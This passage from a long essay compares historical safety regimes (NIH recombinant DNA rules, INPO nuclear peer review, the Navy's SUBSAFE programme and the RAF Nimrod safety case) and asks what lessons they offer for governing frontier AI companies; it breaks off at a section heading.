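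Suppose a biologist in late 1976 wants to find a particular rat gene. The experiment is not on the forbidden list, so she looks up "other mammals" and finds that it requires P3 with EK2. In her grant application, she estimates the hazard herself and describes her precautions. Her university's biohazard committee certifies that she has a suitable laboratory and trained staff. The NIH panel that judges the proposal's scientific merit also checks her estimate, and can refer an unresolved disagreement to the national advisory committee. She then has to get a certified EK2 host and vector.

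If she finds the gene, she can drop to P2 and EK1 once she has fully characterised the bacteria that carry it and has good evidence that they contain no harmful genes. She could also have started one physical or one biological level lower if she had shown that the rat DNA was harmless and purified it to 99 per cent before joining it to the vector. With monkey DNA, she would have needed one of the few P4 laboratories, because nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

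Each kind of barrier backed up the other, as criticality engineers intended with double contingency. The two barriers seem largely independent, since a torn glove does not make a crippled bacterium any hardier. But a researcher who chose the wrong vector could lose the biological barrier without noticing anything in the laboratory.

### The breach at UCSF

Early in 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for rat insulin. Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had built a plasmid, pBR322, that made cloning much easier. NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved it at a meeting in Miami in mid-January, pending more data, but the director had not certified it. According to Cook-Deegan, Boyer telephoned the news to a researcher in his laboratory, who telephoned Axel Ullrich. Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently did not know that approval and certification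 were different things, and he began work. Peter Seeburg, also at UCSF, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

Cook-Deegan gives two dates for when the insulin group learned of the mistake. One is 4 February, at a laboratory meeting, and the other is 1 March, when an NIH official told one of the laboratory's directors. On 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had the gene. The head of his laboratory discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. NIH certified a different vector in April, and Ullrich repeated the work with it. The university announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt.

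The public found out on 30 September, when *Science* reported the breach. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) describes scientists asking how the group had worked so fast under the rules when a Harvard team was taking considerably longer. Investigations by NIH and the university ended without further action. In a later patent case, the parties agreed that the breach began as a mistake but disagreed about what happened after the laboratory discovered it. The judge questioned the findings of the earlier investigations.

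By Cook-Deegan's account, pBR322 was safer than the plasmid Ullrich used for the repeat. Data in May 1977 supported its designers' view of its safety, and NIH certified it on 7 July. The breach therefore exposed a weakness in administration much more than a danger to health. The advisory committee met quarterly while rival laboratories worked around the clock, and an NIH office that admitted it was desperately understaffed often announced certification decisions by telephone. A written notice that pBR322 could not yet be used might have prevented the episode.

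### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The committee set containment levels high at the start, promised a review of the guidelines at least once a year, and allowed lower levels when evidence about the risk or better methods justified them. NIH reduced many of the requirements in a major revision in December 1978 and continued to revise the guidelines every few months.

By then biologists increasingly agreed that an accidental epidemic was very unlikely. They had shown that bacteria exchange genes in nature, which made the experiments look less novel. They also had better data on weakened strains, and the insulin and growth hormone work had made the benefits easier to see. Cook-Deegan cites most of these developments, along with a spirited lobbying campaign by scientists, to explain why Congress lost interest in a law after members had introduced sixteen bills over a few years. The evidence probably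 drove much of the change in opinion, but the people interpreting it wanted to get on with their research. Cook-Deegan thinks the system might have been more rigid if news of the UCSF breach had come out in the spring of 1977, when a law still looked inevitable.

### The main criticisms, and the replies

Critics objected that scientists were judging their own field, and the membership of the advisory committee supports their objection. In July 1976 only one of its fourteen members, a professor of government, came from outside science and medicine. David Hogness, who led the group that wrote the first draft, had signed the 1974 letter and did recombinant experiments himself.

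NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, replied that technical rules had to be written by people who understood the technique. He left wider questions to a second committee, which had heard from lawyers, ethicists, consumer advocates and members of the public in February 1976. NIH also noted that journalists attended its meetings. Their presence made it harder to hide a bad argument, but scientists still set the containment levels, and NIH both funded and policed the research.

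The guidelines also bound only work that NIH supported, so a company using its own money could ignore them. NIH had considered asking for a law that would cover everyone, but feared that Congress would take too long and that a statute would be hard to change. It relied instead on other agencies and industry to follow the guidelines voluntarily. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other agencies had said that they would apply the guidelines to their grantees, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that federal agencies later agreed to require compliance in all the research they funded. Private companies were still not required to comply.

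Asilomar and the guidelines dealt mainly with accidents, leaving out weapons and the ethics of altering people. A US arms-control official had assured David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, that the Biological Weapons Convention already banned the use of recombinant DNA for weapons, but the treaty gave laboratories no procedure for preventing theft or misuse. NIH added that sabotage was hard to discuss when nobody knew whether the technique could produce a dangerous agent. It also said that questions about human heredity needed broad discussion in other forums. NIH had little in place when Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy in 1980, violating both the DNA guidelines and the rules on human experiments. Cline lost several grants. NIH's advisory committee set up a working group on human gene therapy in 1984.

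### What the absence of accidents shows

There is no sign that recombinant DNA caused an outbreak in these years, and Cook-Deegan concludes that the feared hazards did not prove substantial. This makes the rules hard to assess, because if the organisms were harmless, there would have been no outbreak whatever barriers the laboratories had used. The evidence for remote operation at Los Alamos is stronger, because accidents kept happening there without hurting the operators.

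Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations of the guidelines, one at UCSF and one by Cline. A third case, at Harvard, turned out to be missing paperwork, though the scientist's grants for recombinant DNA work were on hold for five months while officials investigated. But a journalist exposed the UCSF breach, which suggests that the system was not good at detecting violations.

The lack of illness also cannot show that the barriers kept everything in. NIH acknowledged that the measures it required for low- and moderate-risk work had reduced but not eliminated laboratory infections with known disease agents. Some recombinant bacteria probably escaped too, and if they were as weak as biologists came to believe, nobody would have noticed.

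## Nuclear power operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear utilities went further after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 than NIH, which checked biologists mainly by reading their proposals. The utilities set up an organisation that sent experienced people into every plant to watch the work, grade it and report the results to the company's chief executive. Unlike the Los Alamos physicists of 1945, these companies already had written procedures, licensed operators and a federal regulator when the accident happened.

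### What the accident exposed

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, lost the water supply that carried away its heat, and it shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained out for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. A gauge suggested that the system held too much water, and their training had stressed the danger of overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had come on automatically, and about half the core melted.

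The operators had done more or less what their instructors had taught them. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors compared eight investigations, reports that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment faults, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

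President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the operators had turned a fairly minor fault into a serious accident, but it put much of the blame on their training, confusing procedures, the companies and the regulator. The commission worried most about attitudes in the industry. People had become convinced that their plants were safe enough, and they tended to confuse meeting the regulations with being safe. The commission wanted the industry to set its own safety standards and have independent evaluators check whether plants met them.

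### Inspection by peers

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) traces its founding to a recommendation by President Carter's panel, but no law required the utilities to join. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), the utilities did not intend INPO to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it had no legal authority over them. Its members funded it through dues.

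Papers sent to the NRC by the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company (Austin, 1988) show how an INPO evaluation worked in the 1980s. INPO had set performance objectives, one of which was that managers should monitor activities at the plant and use what they saw to improve them. A team that included staff from other utilities watched people at work, listed shortcomings and made recommendations. INPO then gave the plant a grade, with 5 the worst, and presented its findings to the chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO made extra visits to plants with poor grades and could evaluate them again sooner.

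INPO also collected reports of faults and near misses and sent the lessons to its members, so operators could train on errors others had made. It reviewed the utilities' training programmes and accredited those that met its standard. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, said in E&E News' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

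Insurance made it hard for a utility to stay out of INPO. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, thinks a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. Reddy explains that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, requires operators to buy as much private insurance as they can. If a major accident exhausts that cover, every operator has to pay an extra premium towards the damage. If the remaining damage came to $1 billion and the owners of a hundred reactors split it equally, each would pay $10 million per reactor, however well it had run its own plant. The insurers also wanted to see INPO's findings. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) insured Philadelphia Electric on the condition that INPO send it every evaluation of the company's reactors.

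### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

After evaluating Philadelphia Electric's two-reactor plant at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, in December 1984, INPO told the company's chief executive that performance was declining. Supervisors were unwilling to correct people, and plant managers thought head office might overrule them if they enforced high standards. A year later INPO gave the plant a rating of 5. In April 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, went to Philadelphia to speak privately with the chief executive because operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the chain reaction, the month before. Similar events had already happened at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators on them.

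In June 1986, according to a later NRC account, the agency fined the company $200,000 after numerous errors by licensed operators and criticised the staff's "generally complacent attitude". An NRC assessment that month also found that managers were more concerned with compliance than with the root causes of their problems, a criticism similar to the one the Kemeny commission had made of the whole industry. INPO returned in October, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

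Less than five months after INPO told the chief executive about the better grade, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on shift. The information came from six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. They went to the NRC after complaints to the company's managers achieved nothing. In later interviews, staff described rubber-band fights, video games and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Evaluators on a scheduled visit could easily miss this, because operators behave better when they know someone is watching, but the engineers were there night after night.

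The reactors kept running for almost fifteen months after INPO first gave the plant its lowest grade, until a federal order stopped them. INPO had more influence on what happened next. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that its recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because head office had not changed its approach. The following month, managers gave the NRC the impression that the trouble was mainly at the plant, which the NRC did not accept. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), a spokesman described the rebuke from NRC chairman Lando Zech as the strongest he had ever heard him give.

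INPO gave the plant a 5 again after its September evaluation. At an October meeting, the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to know the facts. No statute gave INPO that right, but the company agreed after a long telephone conversation.

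On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the board. He called the conduct of the shifts "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior management for it. He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their posts but that apparently nobody at head office had. He sent a copy for each director and asked the company to pass the letter to the insurer NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. NEIL and the co-owners had money at stake, and the NRC could fine the company or close its reactors, which INPO could not do.

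Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and wrote that management accepted full responsibility. He resigned five days later, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The same chronology lists a reported loss of $58 million from the shutdown. According to a 1988 NRC document, the company's restart plan addressed INPO's findings as well as the NRC's own. Zech (1988) wrote that Peach Bottom needed substantial changes at every level of the company, in personnel, in how parts of the organisation worked together and in how staff carried out procedures.

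Pate also objected to parts of the company's plan to add quality controllers on every shift, a larger review board, a management assistance group and outside experts. He thought some of this was necessary but the total was excessive, because it would weaken the responsibility of the managers who ran the plant. He cited the General Electric engineers, whose presence had probably made the operators behave worse. His warning about too many layers of checking seems reasonable, but the engineers are an odd example, because the NRC might have found out about the operators' behaviour much later if the company had not hired them.

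### How far plant performance improved

INPO's record looks better across the whole industry. James Ellis, a former INPO president, summarises it on a slide as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th". The first pair is almost certainly the capability factor, the percentage of full output that a plant can deliver after subtracting losses within its managers' control. Another of his slides shows a median of about 91 per cent from 2007 to 2014. The second pair is probably the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor per year, a useful measure of safety because each shutdown means that something went wrong and the plant's protective systems had to respond. The last figure probably means that workers' radiation doses fell to a sixth of their former level.

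It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. After 1979 the NRC also demanded better training, new emergency procedures and extra technical advisers on each shift. Utilities had a financial reason to keep their reactors running, and some poor performers closed. Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no comparable American plants outside it. Ellis himself calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

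A plant can also have a good capability factor while it is seriously damaged. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns and come to treat them as routine, much as NASA's engineers had accepted damaged O-rings. INPO and the NRC had been overseeing the plant throughout, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection for cracks so that the reactor could run a few weeks longer.

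### Whether the pattern carries over to AI

In *Hostages of Each Other*, his book on INPO's early years, Joseph Rees calls this system communitarian regulation and argues that it was remarkably effective. He thinks it worked partly because every utility's future depended on how the others behaved. Utilities also needed what he calls an industrial morality, a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves, so that they would take a bad report from their peers seriously. The system also needed the NRC in the background for companies that peer pressure could not move. At Peach Bottom the pressure came late and the managers resisted it for years, but eventually they faced directors, co-owners, an insurer and a regulator who had all read the same criticism.

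David Victor, a policy scholar who sits on INPO's advisory board, thinks AI companies should copy much of this. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he distinguishes between two jobs of regulation, learning about new risks and imposing binding rules with penalties. INPO does only the first, and he credits it with making plants safer and more profitable. He wants the large AI firms in the United States to start a small consortium for peer review and expand it later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, which Victor considers similar but not independent enough.

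Victor told KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that the utilities policed each other because the industry was only as viable as its worst performer. He doubts that any loss of control over an AI system so far has been serious enough to make AI companies do the same. Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), similarly describes AI firms as hostages of one another and recommends learning from the nuclear industry. Bhardwaj thinks government regulation is essential, but wants the firms to act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

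Bhardwaj also uses the word "hostages" for a different problem. If one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, he writes, others may feel compelled to follow, or may treat its release of a dangerous model as permission to release their own. A utility with a careless neighbour had a reason to inspect it and nothing to gain by copying it, whereas an AI firm might lose customers if it does not copy a careless rival. Unless an accident at one firm would harm the others more than falling behind would, they have a stronger reason to race than to inspect each other.

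The utilities could also let each other's staff in with little commercial risk, because most of them sold electricity in separate regions to customers who could not switch. Leading AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Victor expects few of them to lend out their best people or risk losing intellectual property. He suggests hiring engineers who already worry about AI safety and paying them well enough to stay. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes Ding's study of US cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because helping meant exposing sensitive information.

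Victor warns that reviewers who do not know what to look for can be worse than none. INPO's evaluators knew what a well-run control room looked like, and that changed slowly, but AI changes much faster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, released four years earlier. An inspector's checklist for the earlier model would have covered few of the later one's risks.

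Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more optimistic in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argue that voluntary bodies can use AI companies' own expertise to reduce risks without overburdening the companies. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded, and two are for national regulators. But aviation and nuclear power already had government agencies that could ground an aircraft or close a reactor, so they offer little evidence about what voluntary bodies can do alone.

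AI companies in the United States face no regulator with powers like the NRC's. Victor thinks this may be AI's biggest problem. Companies in self-regulating industries usually fear that the government will impose something harsher if they fail, and he believes the US government can no longer make that threat credible. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that the voluntary accord AI companies signed in September 2026 will need the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight. RAND researchers who compared seven US security regimes, including the nuclear industry's, report doubts about whether self-regulation is adequate for AI security when companies are under competitive pressure. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on it, told Claims Journal that any oil-industry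 version of INPO would have to come on top of strong federal regulation.

Some writers reject the nuclear comparison. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that use it, lists their objections: AI has uses across the economy, it is hard to detect, private organisations play a large part in developing it, experts disagree about its risks, and it develops quickly and unpredictably. Several of these objections apply to the comparison with nuclear weapons and matter less for power plants, which private companies also ran. The disagreement about risk and the speed of change weaken the comparison more, because peer review depends on inspectors and managers agreeing about what counts as bad practice.

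Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without a close match, since it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, the NRC could stop the danger at Peach Bottom by ordering the plant to shut down, because the reactors were in one place and had one operator. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, no inspector or regulator can recall every copy. Peer review would therefore have to find serious faults before release, whereas INPO had three years to keep returning to Peach Bottom.

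INPO also benefited from having few members. Ellis's slides list 26, and Victor points out that even fewer firms could cover most of the frontier AI market. He fears that if these firms wait, more companies will reach the frontier, in China as well as the United States, and agreement will become harder. The nuclear industry now faces a similar problem. E&E News reports that dozens of newcomers, many founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to enter a business whose safety system developed among a few established utilities.

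## Two certification programmes: US submarines and the RAF Nimrod

In a certification programme, officials examine the evidence on a particular machine and decide whether it is safe enough to use, whereas INPO's evaluators judged how people ran a plant. The US Navy has certified its submarines against flooding since 1963, and forty years later an admiral reported to Congress that it had not lost a certified one. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) approved a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft in the mid-2000s. In September 2006 one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The safety case had listed the hazard that killed them, but nobody had properly assessed it.

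### The loss of USS Thresher

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. Sullivan (2003), who was then in charge of the technical requirements for submarine safety, gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction of the sinking in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

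The exact cause is unknown, but the Navy believes that at least one pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment to stop it. Spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. A crew can still surface without propulsion by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks to force the water out. But Thresher's air system contained too much moisture, which probably froze and blocked the pipes. The tanks emptied too slowly to make up for the water coming in.

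The Navy had some warning about the joints. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints, in which a melted filler metal holds the pipes together, and all of them had to withstand full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. They found that 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the ship's joints would have been substandard. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure was probably between about 250 and 590, provided the inspectors had picked the joints at random.

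The yard therefore had good reason to think that hundreds of joints were weak, but Thresher went to sea anyway. The Navy had many written rules in 1963, but NAVSEA, the command that designs and maintains its ships, acknowledges that the Navy had no real guide to submarine safety.

After the sinking, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. It created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE) in June and issued the certification rules on 20 December. Shipyards began to weld smaller pipes and X-ray the joints, and engineers designed a system that could blow out the ballast tanks seven times as fast as Thresher's.

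### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of the submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Fire, weapons and reactor safety belong to other programmes. The Navy draws a boundary around every structure, system and component that matters for either purpose, and applies the SUBSAFE rules to everything inside it. The rules are expensive to follow, and insisting on them for every part of the submarine would be much harder.

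Suppose a shipyard is replacing a leaking valve on a seawater pipe. Before the work starts, somebody authorises it in writing and states the standard it must meet. The yard has to show that the new valve is made of the right material, from the purchase contract to installation. Workers record how they fitted the valve and how it performed under pressure. The people who authorised, performed and certified the work all sign their names, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine.

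The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence. Without them, Sullivan told Congress, the Navy has no grounds to certify a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The people standing around Slotin at Los Alamos had relied on his reputation, which would not count as evidence under SUBSAFE. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, presents SUBSAFE as a successful safety programme. She adds that an estimate of the probability of failure usually cannot serve as objective quality evidence, because nobody can verify it.

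Three groups at NAVSEA headquarters share the decisions. Technical authorities set the requirements, and only they can approve exceptions. Programme managers manage cost and schedule. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits everyone's compliance. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with representatives of the other two groups present. Any of them can stop the process until a problem is resolved. A second review follows the trials, before the submarine can operate without restrictions. Under this arrangement, the results from Thresher's 145 joints would have gone to people who had no stake in her sailing date.

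In some audits, auditors compare a sample of one submarine's records with the equipment installed on it. In others, they examine an organisation and watch its staff at work. Audits also cover headquarters, which might have helped at Peach Bottom, where INPO's president complained that nobody at head office had lost their job. Designers and senior managers routinely go to sea for a submarine's trials, so some of the people responsible for the work are on board when the crew first tests the vessel.

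Every year, NAVSEA staff have to attend training based on the loss of Thresher. They watch a video about it and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

### What the loss record can show

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Over the next forty years, up to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified Scorpion, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. It is fair to leave her out when judging the effect of certification, but she was still at sea uncertified more than four years after the Navy issued the rules.

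At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen submarines in those forty years. If losses happen independently, the chance of losing one or none at that rate is roughly one in 40,000, so luck does not explain the improvement.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE, because the earlier period includes two world wars and some very primitive submarines. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost only three submarines at sea, or one every six years: Cochino after a fire and battery explosions in 1949, Stickleback after a collision in 1958, and Thresher in 1963. Only Thresher was clearly the kind of loss SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. One such loss before the programme and none afterwards is weak evidence on its own that the programme made the difference.

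The outcomes of accidents are better evidence, as they were for remote operation at Los Alamos. In January 2005 USS San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died and many were hurt, but the pressure hull held and the crew got the submarine to the surface. SUBSAFE is meant to ensure this, although a strong hull design may have mattered as much as the certification.

In 1984, although the Navy had never lost a certified submarine, NAVSEA ordered a thorough evaluation of the programme. The safety office became an independent organisation within the submarine directorate the following year, so this part of the separation of powers came more than two decades after the loss of Thresher. Its auditors found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and several SUBSAFE components had failed. A group of senior reviewers, whose work became more urgent after the Challenger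 accident, found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had started to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements, and the Navy would have missed all these problems if it had counted only sinkings.

Most of these details come from Sullivan, an admiral describing his own programme. He was testifying to the House Science Committee, which was looking for something NASA could copy after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in February 2003. The hearing's charter, *NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges in the Wake of the Columbia Disaster* (2003), cites the investigators' view that NASA's culture and structure had contributed to the accident as much as the physical causes. But Sullivan volunteered the bad findings of the 1980s, and he warned that staff cuts might soon leave NAVSEA unable to support and oversee submarine work properly. After 1998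 NAVSEA had hired more than 1,000 engineers and ended up with only 300 more than before.

### What a safety case is

SUBSAFE mostly checks whether a submarine matches its requirements, whereas a safety case is an argument that the system itself is safe enough. Some researchers now want AI developers to write safety cases for training runs.

A safety case consists of a claim about what is supposed to be true, evidence (tests, records and analysis), and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *CAP 760* (2010), guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, lists writing the case as the last of seven steps. The first six are to describe the system, find its hazards, estimate how severe each one is, estimate how likely it is, evaluate the risk and reduce it.

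Suppose an aircraft has a fuel pipe and a hot-air duct in the same closed compartment. The main claim is that the risk of a fatal fire there is acceptably low on ordinary patrols. The argument is that a fatal fire needs a fuel leak, a surface hot enough to light it, and a failure to put the fire out. Each part needs its own claim and evidence, and somebody should try to find the holes:

| Claim | Evidence | What a sceptic would ask |
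|---|---|---|
| Fuel rarely leaks into the compartment | Leak records and inspections of the joints | Do the records cover old aircraft, and refuelling in flight? |
| Leaked fuel rarely touches a surface that could ignite it | Temperature measurements and inspections of the insulation | Can fuel soak in through gaps in the insulation? |
| A fire would usually be put out | Tests of the extinguisher | Does the extinguisher reach this compartment? |

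Suppose fuel leaks on one flight in 1,000, one leak in 100 reaches a hot surface, and the extinguisher fails one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one fatal fire in a million flights, but only if the failures are independent, the same condition criticality engineers worry about in double contingency. If age both loosens the joints and damages the insulation, perhaps half of all leaks reach bare hot metal, and the risk rises to one in 20,000. If the compartment also turns out to have no extinguisher, the risk is one in 2,000, which is 500 times the original estimate, even though the original test results could all be accurate.

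### The fire on Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in the air and turned towards its operational area over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within another minute the fire had burned through the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they could land. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

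The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. In its executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and that a hot-air duct ignited it. The manufacturers had created the danger in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989.

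BAE Systems, the successor to both firms, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it. But investigators had photographs and recording equipment from the site, and British and American accident agencies confirmed the main findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. Haddon-Cave concluded that the duct was without doubt the source of ignition.

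Nimrods had shown warning signs before the accident. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm, which he called the normalisation of deviance, using Vaughan's phrase. In November 2004, while the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227.

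### How the safety case missed the hazard

New regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the MOD team that managed the aircraft did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures, quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

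Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Haddon-Cave thinks this assumption fatally undermined the work and turned it into a paperwork exercise. Thirty years of successful flying is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence about rare disasters. If an aircraft type makes 10,000 flights without a fatal fire, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of such fires is below about three in 10,000 flights. That calculation also assumes the risk stays constant, but these aircraft were ageing and flying more demanding missions.

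BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. The company's reports sometimes recommended only further work. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not reveal how many hazards remained.

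Either of the other two organisations could have discovered this by reading the reports. The MOD team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The MOD team then went through the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave described the whole safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish" and believed a competent one would have prevented the accident.

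The people who flew and repaired the aircraft at RAF Kinloss could have helped, but nobody asked them. Haddon-Cave found that very few of them knew the safety case existed.

The MOD team was also under a lot of pressure. In the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave describes how the department's logistics organisation tried to cut its costs by 20 per cent between 2000 and 2006. Over this period the MOD abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. It also removed a layer of senior supervision above the head of the Nimrod team, who said he felt "abandoned". Meanwhile the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan required more flying, and delays to the replacement aircraft kept the old Nimrods in service.

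In 1998 the RAF's flight-safety inspectors warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Officials dismissed their report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critique by a campaigner, argues that the decline in airworthiness began before 1998. If so, Haddon-Cave blamed too much on that year's defence review, but the earlier decline would not excuse the people who approved reports they had not read.

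### The reforms

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but call them "Risk Cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to find that it is. He said the cases should be short and easy to understand, and that the services should write them instead of contractors, with front-line crews playing a major part. He also recommended an independent authority to regulate military airworthiness.

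The MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in 2010. The MAA kept the name "safety case", and its manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, includes a chapter on common mistakes that uses the Nimrod as an example. The manual calls for confidence in the case itself, as well as managed hazards and compliance with regulations. The MOD also had the Nimrod's safety case redone. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants' fees for the second version came to more than £3 million, over seven times the reported cost of the first. The RAF retired the Nimrod MR2 in 2010.

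Many of the lessons were available well before BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004. In 2001 Lord Cullen published his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which criticised railway safety cases for faults much like those in the Nimrod's. As Haddon-Cave recounts, witnesses told Cullen that companies relied on outside consultants and wrote the cases to satisfy regulators. Auditors followed the paperwork and seldom asked whether the case was any good. The MOD made safety cases compulsory for its aircraft in 2002 and repeated most of these mistakes.

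Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, has listed such traps. One is what he calls the apologetic safety case, in which the writers explain away awkward facts because redesigning the system would cost too much. He also warns about diagrams of claims and evidence that look so impressive that nobody checks the reasoning. Haddon-Cave, who had seen diagrams several yards long, shared this worry, but he still told nuclear engineers in 2017 that safety cases were invaluable if people used them properly.

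### Why one programme worked better

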